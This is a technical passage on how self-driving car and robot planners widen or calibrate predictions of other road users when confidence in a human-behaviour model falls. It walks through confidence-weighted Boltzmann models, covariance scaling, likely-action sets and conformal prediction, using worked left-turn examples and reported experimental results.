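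When no hypothesis explains an oncoming driver's behaviour, the car cannot ask that driver for demonstrations. Its developers can collect recordings of similar cases and add the goals that explain them, such as looking for a parking space, to a later version of the software. This helps the car predict future drivers, but it comes too late for the current encounter.

For that driver, the ego vehicle may need a fallback manoeuvre. The planner in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) switches to cautious lane-following at a lower speed. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that brakes conservatively when it finds no trajectory that passes its safety checks, and acknowledges that this braking is not as well assured as a checked trajectory. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes robots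 that use large AI models to generate or select a fallback while they are running. Guo and colleagues suggest returning control to a human driver, who must be paying attention and have time to react.

Braking can also be dangerous. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a car ahead steers slightly around debris, the network wrongly predicts that it will change lanes, and the ego vehicle brakes hard enough to risk being hit from behind. In the left turn, the right response depends on when the alarm sounds. While the ego vehicle is still waiting at the line, a false alarm delays the turn by a few seconds, so the engineer can choose a low threshold. Once the ego vehicle is in the oncoming lane, stopping may leave it in the other car's path, so the planner needs to find a safe way out of the lane before the turn begins.

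## Widening the predictions when confidence falls

When confidence in the human model falls, the planner has to keep the ego vehicle away from more of the road. It can average its forecasts over the belief about β, widen a neural network's forecast, or treat every action above a minimum probability as possible. Each approach relies on a different part of the human model remaining correct.

### Averaging over the belief in β

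Fisac and colleagues make one forecast for each β on the grid. Each forecast starts from the person's present state and moves forward one step at a time:

P(x′ | β) = Σ P(u | x, β) P(x | β)

The sum runs over every state x and action u that lead to x′. At the future moment it needs, the planner averages these forecasts using its current belief b:

P(x′) = Σ b(β) P(x′ | β)

Suppose the oncoming driver in the left-turn example is travelling at 12 metres per second. In each one-second forecast step, braking lowers the car's speed by 4 metres per second, coasting leaves it unchanged, and accelerating raises it by 2. In two seconds the car covers between 16 metres (braking twice) and 28 metres (accelerating twice). The ego vehicle needs those two seconds to clear a point 26 metres ahead of the oncoming car. A collision therefore happens only if the driver accelerates in the first second and then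 coasts or accelerates again.

The table gives the chance of each distance, with the Q-values kept the same in both steps for simplicity.

| Distance covered in 2 seconds | β = 3 only | Belief after three brakings | Belief after three brakings and an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 m | 95% | 86% | 53% |
| 22–25 m | 5% | 13% | 37% |
| 27–28 m | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 10% |

The 10 percent comes mostly from β = 0.1, which gives these distances a probability of 17 percent and has a belief of 0.55.

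The planner should average only at the end, because a driver who accelerates in the first second probably has a low β, which makes another surprise more likely. If the planner averaged after every step, it would allow the driver to be erratic in one second and predictable in the next, and the 10 percent would drop to 8.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) applied this method to simulated cars. When a car swerved around a pothole that the software had no information about, the forecast widened near the pothole and was narrower elsewhere. When another car turned onto an unmapped access road, confidence fell as soon as the turn began. The cars followed scripted paths and no other vehicle had to avoid them, so these examples illustrate the forecasts but do not measure safety.

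Lowering β widens a forecast less than one might expect, because the model treats the errors in successive steps as independent, so they partly cancel. A person who takes 20 half-metre steps straight towards a goal the model doesn't include ends up 10 metres away. At β = 0, the model picks a random direction for each step and typically places the person only about 2.2 metres away. This may be one reason Fisac and colleagues' drone came closer to people avoiding the coffee spill when its β was fixed at 0.05 than when it inferred β.

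### When a wider forecast lowers the risk

Spreading out a probability distribution can also make a dangerous place look safe. Suppose a planner forecasts a pedestrian's position as a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and the ego vehicle's path would occupy a one-metre square centred 1.5 metres from its mean.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance that the pedestrian is in the square |
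|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.5% |
| 1 m | 5.2% |
| 2 m | 3.0% |
| 4 m | 0.9% |

With a 1 percent risk limit, the ego vehicle drives on when the spread in the pedestrian's predicted position is 0.4 metres, stops when it is 1 or 2 metres, and drives on again at 4 metres, where the prediction is most uncertain.

This is the probability dilution described earlier. When Serfling and colleagues made their robot underconfident about its own position as well as about pedestrians, its average predicted risk in the densest crowd fell from 1.6 to 0.8 percent per time step, but the share of time steps it spent within collision distance of someone rose from 4.1 to 4.8 percent.

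The way a planner combines risk over time can make dilution worse. Fisac and colleagues' drone used the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole plan. If a widened forecast spreads the danger over five moments with a 0.8 percent risk each, the plan stays within a 1 percent limit, although its total risk could be as high as 4 percent.

The other two ways of widening avoid this problem because they produce a bounded region that the ego vehicle must stay out of entirely. When the region is enlarged, every place already inside it remains off limits.

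### Stretching a neural network's forecast

Many learned predictors output a mean and a covariance instead of a reward. The mean μ is the most likely acceleration and turning rate at each future moment, and the covariance Σ describes how far the actual values may spread around it. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Kensuke Nakamura and Somil Bansal divide the covariance by β:

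u ~ N(μ, Σ/β)

At β = 1 the forecast is unchanged. A smaller β multiplies every standard deviation by 1/√β. (The highway predictor described earlier uses β the other way round.)

The planner keeps a belief over just two values, 1 and a lower limit that Nakamura and Bansal set to 0.03, and uses the weighted average of the two as β. The spread therefore grows slowly at first and much faster as the belief in the lower value approaches certainty:

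| Belief in the lower value | β | Standard deviation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.515 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.127 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.040 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 5.8 |

This matters less than it may seem because the belief changes quickly. A single acceleration three standard deviations from the mean raises the belief in the lower value from 50 to 93 percent.

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the planner cuts it off. For each control, it keeps the central range that has probability γ. Nakamura and Bansal set γ to 0.075, which keeps only the values within 0.09 standard deviations of the mean. If the network's standard deviation for acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the range extends 0.19 either side of the mean at full confidence and 1.09 at β = 0.03. If the car's acceleration stays at the edge of the range for three seconds, the car ends up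 0.8 metres from its expected position at full confidence and 4.9 metres from it at β = 0.03.

Such a narrow range can still give a large region because the method assumes the driver may hold the most extreme allowed value for the whole three seconds. The researchers chose γ so that the regions at full confidence resembled those found by sampling from the network. But even at the lowest confidence, the range contains only about 41 percent of the network's original distribution for each control, so a driver can behave in a way that was fairly likely under that distribution and still leave the predicted region.

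### Looking up the region instead of computing it

The planner needs the forward reachable tube, which contains every state the other car could occupy at any moment in the next three seconds. Computing a tube takes too long to repeat whenever β changes. The usual method divides the possible states into a grid, and the number of grid points grows so fast with the number of variables that the method is practical only for about six variables or fewer.

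Nakamura and Bansal do the reachability computation in advance for all the control ranges that the planner might need. They add the upper and lower limits on acceleration and turning rate to the car's state as variables that never change. To limit the number of variables, they use only the limits at the start and end of the three seconds and interpolate linearly between them. They solve the resulting 14-dimensional problem with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation without a grid.

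On the road, the planner gives the trained network the current limits and checks whether the ego vehicle's path enters the tube. A check took 3.7 milliseconds on average in simulation. The researchers used one trained network for both traffic scenes they tested, but it can be used only for control ranges covered in training.

### Two seconds of extra warning

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from the nuScenes recordings. The forecasts came from Trajectron++, a neural network that uses lane maps and the recent motion of nearby vehicles. A simulated ego vehicle drove straight at 21 metres per second (47 mph) and braked if its path entered the other car's tube.

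In one scene, a car waiting in the rightmost lane began a U-turn across the ego vehicle's path. Trajectron++ predicted that it would stay where it was or move off slowly. In the other, a driver went past a stop sign too early while the neighbouring cars stayed behind the line. Trajectron++, which takes neighbours into account, predicted that this car would stay too.

| Scene | Conflict detected with confidence estimate | Conflict detected without it |
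|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m before the stop line | 10.5 m before the stop line |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m before the stop line | 5.8 m before the stop line |

With the confidence estimate, the ego vehicle stopped at the line in both scenes, braking at 4.2 and 4.6 metres per second squared. Without the estimate, it braked as hard as it could, at 10 metres per second squared, and still hit the other car. Stopping from 21 metres per second at that rate takes 22 metres, so in the U-turn scene the vehicle stopped about 12 metres past the line.

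The recordings give positions every half second, and the ego vehicle covers 10.5 metres in that time. The warning therefore came four updates, or two seconds, earlier in both scenes. A caption in the paper gives 37.3 metres for the stop-sign scene instead of 47.8. The difference is the distance covered in one update. The braking reported for that scene matches the 47.8-metre figure.

The researchers selected these two scenes from a set of 1,000 because such manoeuvres are rare in the data and the network was likely to predict them badly. They also tuned the lower limit on β by hand on the same scenes, until the ego vehicle stopped safely without being too cautious. The results show that the method can provide two seconds of extra warning when a forecast fails, but not how often it would do so in other scenes, or how often it would make the vehicle brake for a driver who was behaving normally.

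Changing the lower limit had little effect on how fast confidence fell in the U-turn scene, but a higher limit made confidence recover later, because a correct forecast is weaker evidence when the two values of β are closer together. If a control matches the mean exactly, it is 5.8 times as likely at β = 1 as at β = 0.03, but only 3.7 times as likely as at β = 0.075. Raising the limit to keep the region small therefore also keeps the ego vehicle cautious for longer.

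Dividing the covariance by β does not change the mean. Suppose the network predicts that a waiting car will stay still, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared. At β = 0.03, the allowed range ends at 0.54 metres per second squared. A driver who pulls out at 2 metres per second squared is outside that range, and the planner is protected only once the network's next forecasts reflect the car's movement.

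### Keeping every action that is likely enough

Bansal and colleagues use the human model only to rule out unlikely actions. Their predictor keeps every action whose probability is at least δ:

U(z) = {u : P(u | z) ≥ δ}

It then treats all the remaining actions as equally possible. The joint state z combines the person's physical state and the planner's belief about them. If δ is zero, no actions are ruled out and the result is the full forward reachable set.

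The belief has to be part of the state because it changes during the forecast. In the left turn, suppose the driver has braked three times and δ is 0.05. The planner gives braking a probability of 86 percent, coasting 12 percent and accelerating 2 percent, so it rules out accelerating in the first second. What it allows in the second second depends on the first:

| Action in the first second | Chance of accelerating next | Actions allowed in the second second |
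|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.3% | Brake, coast |
| Coast | 5.6% | Brake, coast, accelerate |

If the driver coasts, this slight departure from the model lowers confidence and makes acceleration likely enough to keep in the prediction. The furthest predicted position is 25 metres, reached by coasting and then accelerating, so the ego vehicle may turn. If the driver has just accelerated, all three actions stay above 5 percent throughout, and the predicted region runs from 16 to 28 metres.

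Bajcsy, whose dissertation describes the method more fully, warns against using the starting belief at every step, because the person would then seem to choose a new intention each time, unrelated to what they had just done.

The researchers work in continuous time, so they also need a rule for how the belief b changes from moment to moment:

db/dt = f (b_new − b) + k(b)

Here b_new is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the person's action, f is how often the robot observes the person, and k describes how people change their minds. The software starts from the current position and belief, applies every allowed action, and collects every combination of position and belief that the person could reach. It then discards the beliefs and keeps the positions, which the robot must avoid.

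### When the region contains the true motion

The method comes with a guarantee that does not require correct probabilities. Write θ* for the person's true intention, which the planner does not know. The condition is:

if P(u | x, θ*) ≥ δ, then P(u | z) ≥ δ, for every action u

Any action that meets the likelihood threshold given what the person really wants must also meet it under the planner's current belief. If this holds, the region contains every state the person can reach through such actions. The planner may be badly wrong about how likely an action is, as long as it puts the action on the right side of the threshold.

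Suppose the oncoming driver is in a hurry and accelerates half the time, while the planner gives accelerating a probability of 2.2 percent. At δ = 0.05 the condition fails and the driver can leave the region. At δ = 0.02 the planner still includes acceleration, even though its estimate is too low by a factor of more than 20. The planner cannot check the condition during the drive, because the condition depends on the person's true intention, but an engineer can use it to understand what kind of error the method can handle.

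### A goal between two goals

Bansal and colleagues tested the predictor with a person walking towards a wheeled robot. In the robot's model, the person was walking to one of two goals, one on each side, and their heading varied around the direction of that goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The person actually walked straight ahead, to a point midway between the two goals.

With the ordinary Bayesian predictor, the robot collided with the person. Any single step straight ahead was plausible under the model, but the model treated each step's deviation from the goal direction as an independent error, which made a series of deviations in the same direction very improbable. After a few seconds, the model assigned nearly all the probability to movement towards one goal or the other, so the robot planned to go through the gap.

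The likely-action set does not multiply these probabilities together. Walking straight ahead was allowed at every step, so the region included the person's real path, even with δ as high as 0.2. The robot changed course early and avoided the person. When it used the full forward reachable set, it had to leave the test area to avoid them.

The researchers showed this in simulation and in a room with a real robot and a person, where a motion capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second. The demonstration covers one situation, chosen because the Bayesian predictor fails in it.

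Bajcsy later compared the predictors, with δ = 0.02, on a wider range of simulated walkers. Some walked to a known goal with varying amounts of random error, some to one of seven unlisted goals, and some around an obstacle the robot did not know about. A prediction counted as accurate if it contained the person's true positions over the whole forecast period. As the walkers departed further from the model, the Bayesian predictor's accuracy dropped more than that of the likely-action set. In the tests with random error, the set took up about 45 percent of the full forward reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian prediction.

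In one of the obstacle examples, a person heading for one goal first moved towards the other to get around the obstacle. The robot's belief in the wrong goal rose sharply and the Bayesian forecast shifted towards that goal, but the likely-action set still contained the person's path.

### Setting the threshold

If δ is too high, an early mistake in the forecast can reinforce itself. Bansal and colleagues describe a robot that starts 80 percent sure of one goal. A high δ at first allows only steps towards that goal. Each predicted step makes the robot surer of the goal, which skews the later forecast further towards it. Setting δ to 0.1 also allows steps towards the other goal, so the predicted region spreads in both directions.

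The right value of δ also depends on how the engineer describes the actions. Dividing "accelerate" into several throttle settings makes each setting less likely than the original action and can push all of them below δ, which is another form of the duplicates problem. For a continuous action such as a heading, δ is a probability density, so its value changes with the unit of angle.

If a planner combines likely-action sets with a changing β, δ has to stay below the probability that each action would have under a uniform choice. With 96 possible actions, each has a probability of about 1 percent at β = 0. A δ of 0.02 would then rule out every action, and the predicted region would disappear just when there is no confidence left in the human model.

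### What each method costs and when it suits

| Method | What must still be right | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over β | The probabilities at some β on the grid | Grows with the numbers of states, actions and β values | Too little probability on purposeful movement to an unlisted goal |
| Scaling the covariance | The mean of the forecast, roughly | Training in advance, then about 4 milliseconds per check | Widening around a wrong mean |
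| Likely-action sets | The division into likely and unlikely actions | Grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses | A threshold that rules out the true action |

Averaging suits a planner with an explicit list of goals and a limit on collision risk, because it is the only one of the three methods that gives a probability. Bajcsy used it in a simulation of five robots among ten pedestrians, where each two-second forecast took about 0.15 seconds per person on a desktop computer. Lu and colleagues later developed a much faster GPU version.

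Scaling the covariance suits a planner that already has a learned predictor. The engineer doesn't have to list goals or retrain the predictor, and the predicted region can change at every update. Scaling works best when the network predicts the right manoeuvre but underestimates the uncertainty in its details. If the network predicts the wrong manoeuvre, the region may have to grow very large to include what the driver is doing.

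Likely-action sets suit cases with few hypotheses and simple motion. The walker needed three dimensions, two for position and one for the belief. A car needs four for its position, heading and speed, and a joint belief over two goals and three values of β adds five more. With 50 grid points per dimension, the walker's problem has 125,000 points and the car's has about 2 quadrillion.

Bajcsy reports that the computation needed for likely-action sets grows only linearly with the length of the forecast, while the Bayesian predictor became impractical for forecasts longer than 1.8 seconds when people could change their goals. That predictor tracked every possible sequence of goals separately. A planner can avoid this by keeping one probability for each combination of position and current goal, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the sets.

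All three methods can widen their predictions until they cover the whole road. Lu and colleagues' forecasts covered most of a room when several people were in it. One of their planners kept following its previous path whenever it found no collision-free path. That previous path may have been planned when the forecasts were narrower, so the robot can end up relying on a prediction just after confidence in it has fallen. The forecasts also sometimes passed through obstacles, which blocked space that nobody could reach by that route.

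They could also miss risk where people's forecasts overlapped. The software kept only the highest probability at each place, and the planner penalised a collision risk of 10 percent or more. If two people each have a 6 percent chance of being at the same spot, the chance that someone is there is nearly 12 percent, but the software records 6 percent and the planner applies no penalty.

If the predicted region fills the road while the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left, the vehicle is only delayed, but if it is already in the oncoming lane, it may have nowhere to go. The same is true of a false alarm. Backward reachable tubes can serve as a separate safeguard.

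In the left turn, all three methods, with reasonable settings, would make the ego vehicle wait after an unexpected acceleration. The decision is harder earlier, when the driver has braked three times and done nothing unusual. Averaging over β puts the risk at 1.03 percent, just above the limit, so the ego vehicle waits. A likely-action set lets it turn with δ = 0.05 but not with δ = 0.02. An engineer therefore needs a better basis for these settings than hand-tuning, such as the measured error of past forecasts against what drivers did.

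## Sizing prediction regions from measured errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of a prediction region from a predictor's past errors. It doesn't need a correct model of how people choose, so an engineer can apply it to a Boltzmann model, a neural network or the assumption that every car keeps its current speed. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book, and roboticists have since used it to plan around people.

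### From past errors to a radius

The engineer first chooses α, the share of forecasts that may miss. The next step is to collect n past forecasts, measure how far each was from what happened, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The radius is the error with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If the next driver is no different from the earlier ones, the new error is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions: below all the old errors, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all. In 95 of those positions it is no larger than the radius.

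Suppose the 95th smallest error in two-second forecasts of oncoming cars is 4 metres. To turn left, the ego vehicle has to clear a point 26 metres ahead of the oncoming car. If the forecast distance for the car is 20 metres in two seconds, the prediction region ends at 24 metres, short of that point, and the ego vehicle may turn.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, state that the radius is infinite when the sample is so small that the rank is larger than n. A finite radius therefore requires at least 19 errors for a miss rate of 5 percent and at least 99 for a rate of 1 percent.

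The errors should come from separate encounters, because successive forecasts for the same car tend to have similar errors. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) counts each whole drive as one observation and uses its largest error, so the guarantee applies to every forecast evaluated in a new drive.

### What the guarantee covers

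The probability that a new forecast's error exceeds the radius is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, but a worse predictor gets a larger radius.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over drivers, and an engineer has only one calibration set. Binny and Dixit give a formula for this case. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the resulting radius has a 5 percent chance of having true coverage below about 91 percent. With 999 errors, that threshold rises to about 94 percent.

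A bigger problem is that the guarantee holds only on average across drivers, so it does not give the probability that the region contains a particular driver in a particular situation. If one driver in 20 is unusual, a radius that covers 99 percent of ordinary drivers and only 20 percent of unusual ones still has an average coverage of 95 percent.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of situation. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this on nuPlan, a large set of recorded city driving. For a target coverage of 90 percent, they obtained these results:

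| Situation | Average area of the region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96 m² | 96.9% |
| Roundabout | 118 m² | 92.8% |
| Lane change | 233 m² | 88.3% |
| Intersection | 691 m² | 91.6% |

The intersection region is seven times the size of the one for normal driving, so one radius for all situations would probably be too small at intersections and needlessly large elsewhere. The coverage figures are also somewhat generous, because the predictor outputs several possible paths and a forecast counts as correct if the region around any of them contains the true path. A planner does not know in advance which region that will be, so it would have to avoid all of them.

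Chang and Ahmed calibrated a planner's estimate of the distance between the ego vehicle and other road users. Their score measures how far the planner overestimated this clearance for the path it chose. They calibrated on 150 nuPlan drives and tested on another 150, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. When the planner relied on a single predicted future, they had to subtract 1.43 metres from its estimate, and 68.7 percent of the chosen paths still had a guaranteed clearance of zero or more. When the planner averaged the worst 10 percent of its sampled futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3 percent. Coverage was above 90 percent in both cases.

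The correction for the single-future method also varied by city: 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. Each city had only 50 calibration drives, so the correction was the 46th smallest error, and a few bad drives were enough to make it large.

A calibrated region can still adapt to the individual driver if the engineer divides each error by the spread that the planner predicted for that forecast. Suppose the 95th smallest ratio is 2.4. Each region's radius is then 2.4 times the predicted spread, so a driver with a spread of 0.5 metres gets a radius of 1.2 metres, and one whose spread has grown to 1.5 metres because confidence in the model has fallen gets 3.6 metres. The estimate of β therefore affects how wide one driver's region is relative to another's, while the measured errors set the factor that scales them all. The guarantee still holds only on average across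 drivers.

### Adjusting the radius while driving

Traffic changes, and old errors may stop representing new ones. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, changes the miss rate used in the rank formula after every forecast:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the region missed and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t from 0.05 to 0.0025, and each hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits make up for one miss. The table shows the effect on a planner with 99 stored errors.

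| Event | α_t afterwards | Rank | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 95 | 95th smallest error |
| Miss | 0.0025 | 100 | Infinite |
| Hit | 0.005 | 100 | Infinite |
| Hit | 0.0075 | 100 | Infinite |
| Hit | 0.01 | 99 | Largest error |
| 16 more hits | 0.05 | 95 | 95th smallest error |

A single miss therefore makes the planner treat the whole road as occupied for three forecasts. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, repeatedly saw such infinite regions when testing a simulated robot among eight pedestrians. The robot reached its goal in time in 20 percent of runs with the adaptive rule, and in every run with either of two rules that kept the regions finite. However, it collided in 20 percent of runs with these two rules, compared with 10 percent with the adaptive one. Their main comparison used ten runs per setting, so the difference in collisions may be a single run.

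A smaller γ makes each adjustment smaller. At γ = 0.005, one miss moves the rank only from 95 to 96, but the planner can miss nine times in a row before the radius becomes infinite.

The adaptive rule is slower and cruder than the update of β. In the left turn, updating β after one observed acceleration immediately raises the predicted chance of another from 2 to 17 percent. The adaptive rule cannot score a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed, and it treats a miss of 10 centimetres the same as a miss of 10 metres. But it does not depend on the Boltzmann model, so it also corrects for errors that no value of β can describe.

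It also comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the drivers do. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

number of misses = αT + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / γ

With α = γ = 0.05, α_t can never fall below −0.0475, because once it reaches zero, the region is infinite and the next forecast cannot miss. Therefore, if each result arrives before the next forecast, at most 51 of 1,000 forecasts can miss.

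A long-run coverage rate does not restrict when the misses happen, so it does not limit the risk in a single left turn. A day's driving could reach 95 percent coverage with 950 correct forecasts of cars that never came near the ego vehicle and 50 misses for cars that crossed its path. A useless predictor that repeatedly outputs 19 infinite regions and then one empty region also achieves 95 percent coverage.

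CoCoNav's guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to somebody, but the limit rises with every step at which the robot failed to track a nearby pedestrian or found no action that passed its safety check. These steps are likely to include the most dangerous moments.

### Regions that a car could reach

A circle around a predicted position includes places a car cannot reach, such as a spot several metres to its side. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by calibrating a car's accelerations and turning rates and computing where those controls could take it.

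The method starts with a neural network's forecast of the controls and the network's own measure of uncertainty. A quantile regression, fitted to recent errors, then relates this uncertainty to the actual error. It estimates a low and a high quantile by penalising underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 97.5 percent quantile, for example, it penalises an estimate that is too low 39 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This gives an approximate range for each control.

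The conformal step widens or narrows that range with a number θ:

θ_new = θ + ξ(miss − α)

Here ξ is the step size. A miss raises θ and widens the range, while a hit narrows it slightly. The long-run miss rate approaches α, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Finally, a reachability calculation turns the range of controls into a region of the road.

With several cars nearby, the planner needs a stricter α for each. If the regions for N cars may together miss at most 5 percent of the time, Muthali and colleagues use

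α = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

For three cars, the formula gives 1.70 percent. It assumes that the cars act independently, given what has happened so far. Dividing 5 percent by three gives 1.67 percent without that assumption, so an engineer gains almost nothing by assuming independence.

On 100 scenes from the nuScenes recordings, the calibrated regions covered all three cars between 96.2 and 98.5 percent of the time, depending on the forecast horizon. The covariance-scaling method of Nakamura and Bansal reached 81.6 to 92.6 percent, below the 95 percent target. The calibrated regions were also smaller. At half a second ahead they measured 39 square metres against 57, and at three seconds 3,713 against 4,285, which is still about half the size of a soccer pitch.

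In 200 scenes from Waymo's recordings, a planner using the calibrated regions covered 54 percent of the distance to its goal without a collision, compared with 49 percent for Nakamura and Bansal's method. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the ego vehicle. Removing the conformal step and relying on quantile regression alone lowered three-second coverage from 96.5 to 80.0 percent.

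The method calibrated on the first 13 seconds of each nuScenes scene, or 26 observations at two per second. At a miss rate of 1.7 percent, those observations would include less than one miss on average. The good coverage must therefore depend heavily on the starting settings and the network's uncertainty, since the long-run guarantee hardly applies over so few observations.

### When the plan changes the errors

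The main objection is that people react to the ego vehicle. Suppose an engineer collects errors while the ego vehicle waits for every oncoming car. The drivers mostly carry straight on, so the errors are small and the calibrated radius lets the vehicle turn more often. Some drivers now brake or swerve because it is turning, and the old errors no longer describe them. Their new behaviour changes the radius that the planner needs, which changes the plan again. The errors from before and after the vehicle starts turning more often are not exchangeable, so the guarantee fails.

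*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that use knowledge of the change to reweight the calibration data from methods that react after errors appear. Adaptive conformal prediction is in the second group, so its first errors happen on the road. Three other approaches from 2025 and 2026 try to correct the radius of the prediction region before anyone relies on it.

#### Recalibrating until the radius settles

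Binny and Dixit run the planner, collect new errors, compute a new radius and repeat until the radius stops changing. They prove that this works if the loop is a contraction, meaning that any change in the distribution of people's movements leads to a smaller change in the next round. Suppose a planner with radius r causes errors that require a radius of 1 + 0.5r metres. Starting from zero, the radius goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres and approaches 2. If the errors required 1 + 1.5r, the radius would grow without limit.

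The method was tested on simulated vehicles that avoid one another. In the two-vehicle tests, the target miss rate was 15 percent and only one vehicle used conformal regions. In the three-vehicle tests, the target was 10 percent and all three vehicles used them. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions / success / misses | Three vehicles: collisions / success / misses |
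|---|---|---|
| No regions | 43% / 57% / – | 35% / 24.5% / – |
| Calibrated once | 0% / 90.5% / 0.3% | 2.3% / 88.5% / 40% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% / 96.5% / 12% | 1.0% / 87.5% / 11% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 1.5% / 97% / 4% | 0% / 97% / 7% |

A single calibration made the ego vehicle too cautious when one other vehicle was present, sometimes to the point of deadlock, and made the prediction regions far too small when two were present, so engineers cannot assume that ignoring other vehicles' reactions errs on the safe side.

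The guarantee applies only once the radius has settled, which may never happen. In the three-vehicle test, the radius of the version without retraining started changing again when the researchers ran more rounds. That version's miss rate was also slightly above its target. Planning software controlled the other vehicles, so the experiment does not show whether people's reactions would settle in the same way.

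#### Adding a margin for the change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which allows for data that may shift by up to a known amount, and treat the change of plan as the cause of the shift. If q is the radius measured under the old plan, the new radius must be at least

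q + S × (largest change in the ego vehicle's controls)

where S limits how far other people's paths can move per unit of change in those controls. The new plan depends on the new radius, so the two have to be solved together. The researchers combine S with the planner's sensitivity to the radius in one number, κ. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the old radius r, the solution is

r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

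With r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 metres. The 0.2 metres above q allows for reactions to the new plan. If q is larger than r, the new radius is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), and it grows by more than the measured errors alone would require.

The guarantee holds only if the starting radius is already safe, there is a known limit on how strongly people react, and the planner can find a path outside the region. With 1,000 runs, a 10 percent miss rate and 95 percent certainty, the method uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third.

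In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, and the predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. The prediction region's radius shrank to about 0.78 metres while coverage stayed at the 90 percent target. Recalibrating without the margin reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds. Two methods that never updated their measured errors ended up with radii of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero.

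In a second test, a drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, although κ was 0.6 and the convergence proof did not apply. All the methods compared, including those without the margin, avoided every collision, so this test shows a gain in efficiency but not in safety.

The limit S is hard to justify on a road because it assumes that a small change in the ego vehicle's plan causes only a proportionally small change in what others do. If the ego vehicle creeps forward by half a metre, an oncoming driver may brake instead of going through, and two seconds later be many metres short of where they would have been. A value of S large enough to include such switches could make the region fill the intersection. The method also keeps the plan fixed for a whole run and repeats it many times to collect errors, whereas a car replans continually and meets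 each driver once.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the same kind of margin to teams of robots that affect one another. The guarantee can allow a set number of failures, for example by requiring only four of five robots to stay within their error limits. Unlike strangers in traffic, the robots share their scores.

#### Calibrating for today's conditions

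*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes that the planner can observe, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. A generative model learns how prediction errors vary with a measured condition. On the road, the planner measures the condition, generates synthetic errors to match it, and sets the radius from them. It then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors. The guarantee holds if that difference is no larger than the engineer assumed and the planner always finds a feasible path. The researchers estimate the difference from test data, using data from similar conditions when they have none for the current one.

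The experiments simulated an ego vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, whose average sideways speed was the measured condition. The generative model was trained on five shifted environments, and testing covered those and five new ones. When the ego vehicle followed its first plan without updating it, calibration from the original environment led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic errors without the margin also led to some. With the margin, safety was nearly perfect and coverage stayed at the 90 percent target in all ten environments. Replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone does not show that the prediction regions have the right coverage.

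Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the synthetic errors and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. At 40 mph, an oncoming car travels 9 metres in half a second.

The researchers leave reactions to the ego vehicle for future work. In the left-turn example, their method could enlarge the prediction region on a foggy evening, when most drivers behave differently, but not for a driver who brakes or swerves because the ego vehicle has started to turn.

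## Combining predictions with worst-case reachability

A conformal region covers most drivers on average, but a planner also needs protection from the driver who leaves it. Worst-case reachability provides this by accounting for everything the other driver is able to do. This leaves the planner much less road to use, so researchers have tried to recover some of it by using predictions to limit which actions the worst case has to include.

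### The cost of the worst case

Suppose another car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its driver may choose any acceleration between −6 and 3 metres per second squared. At a constant acceleration a, the car covers 15t + at²/2 metres in t seconds. The table compares the full range of accelerations with a narrower one.

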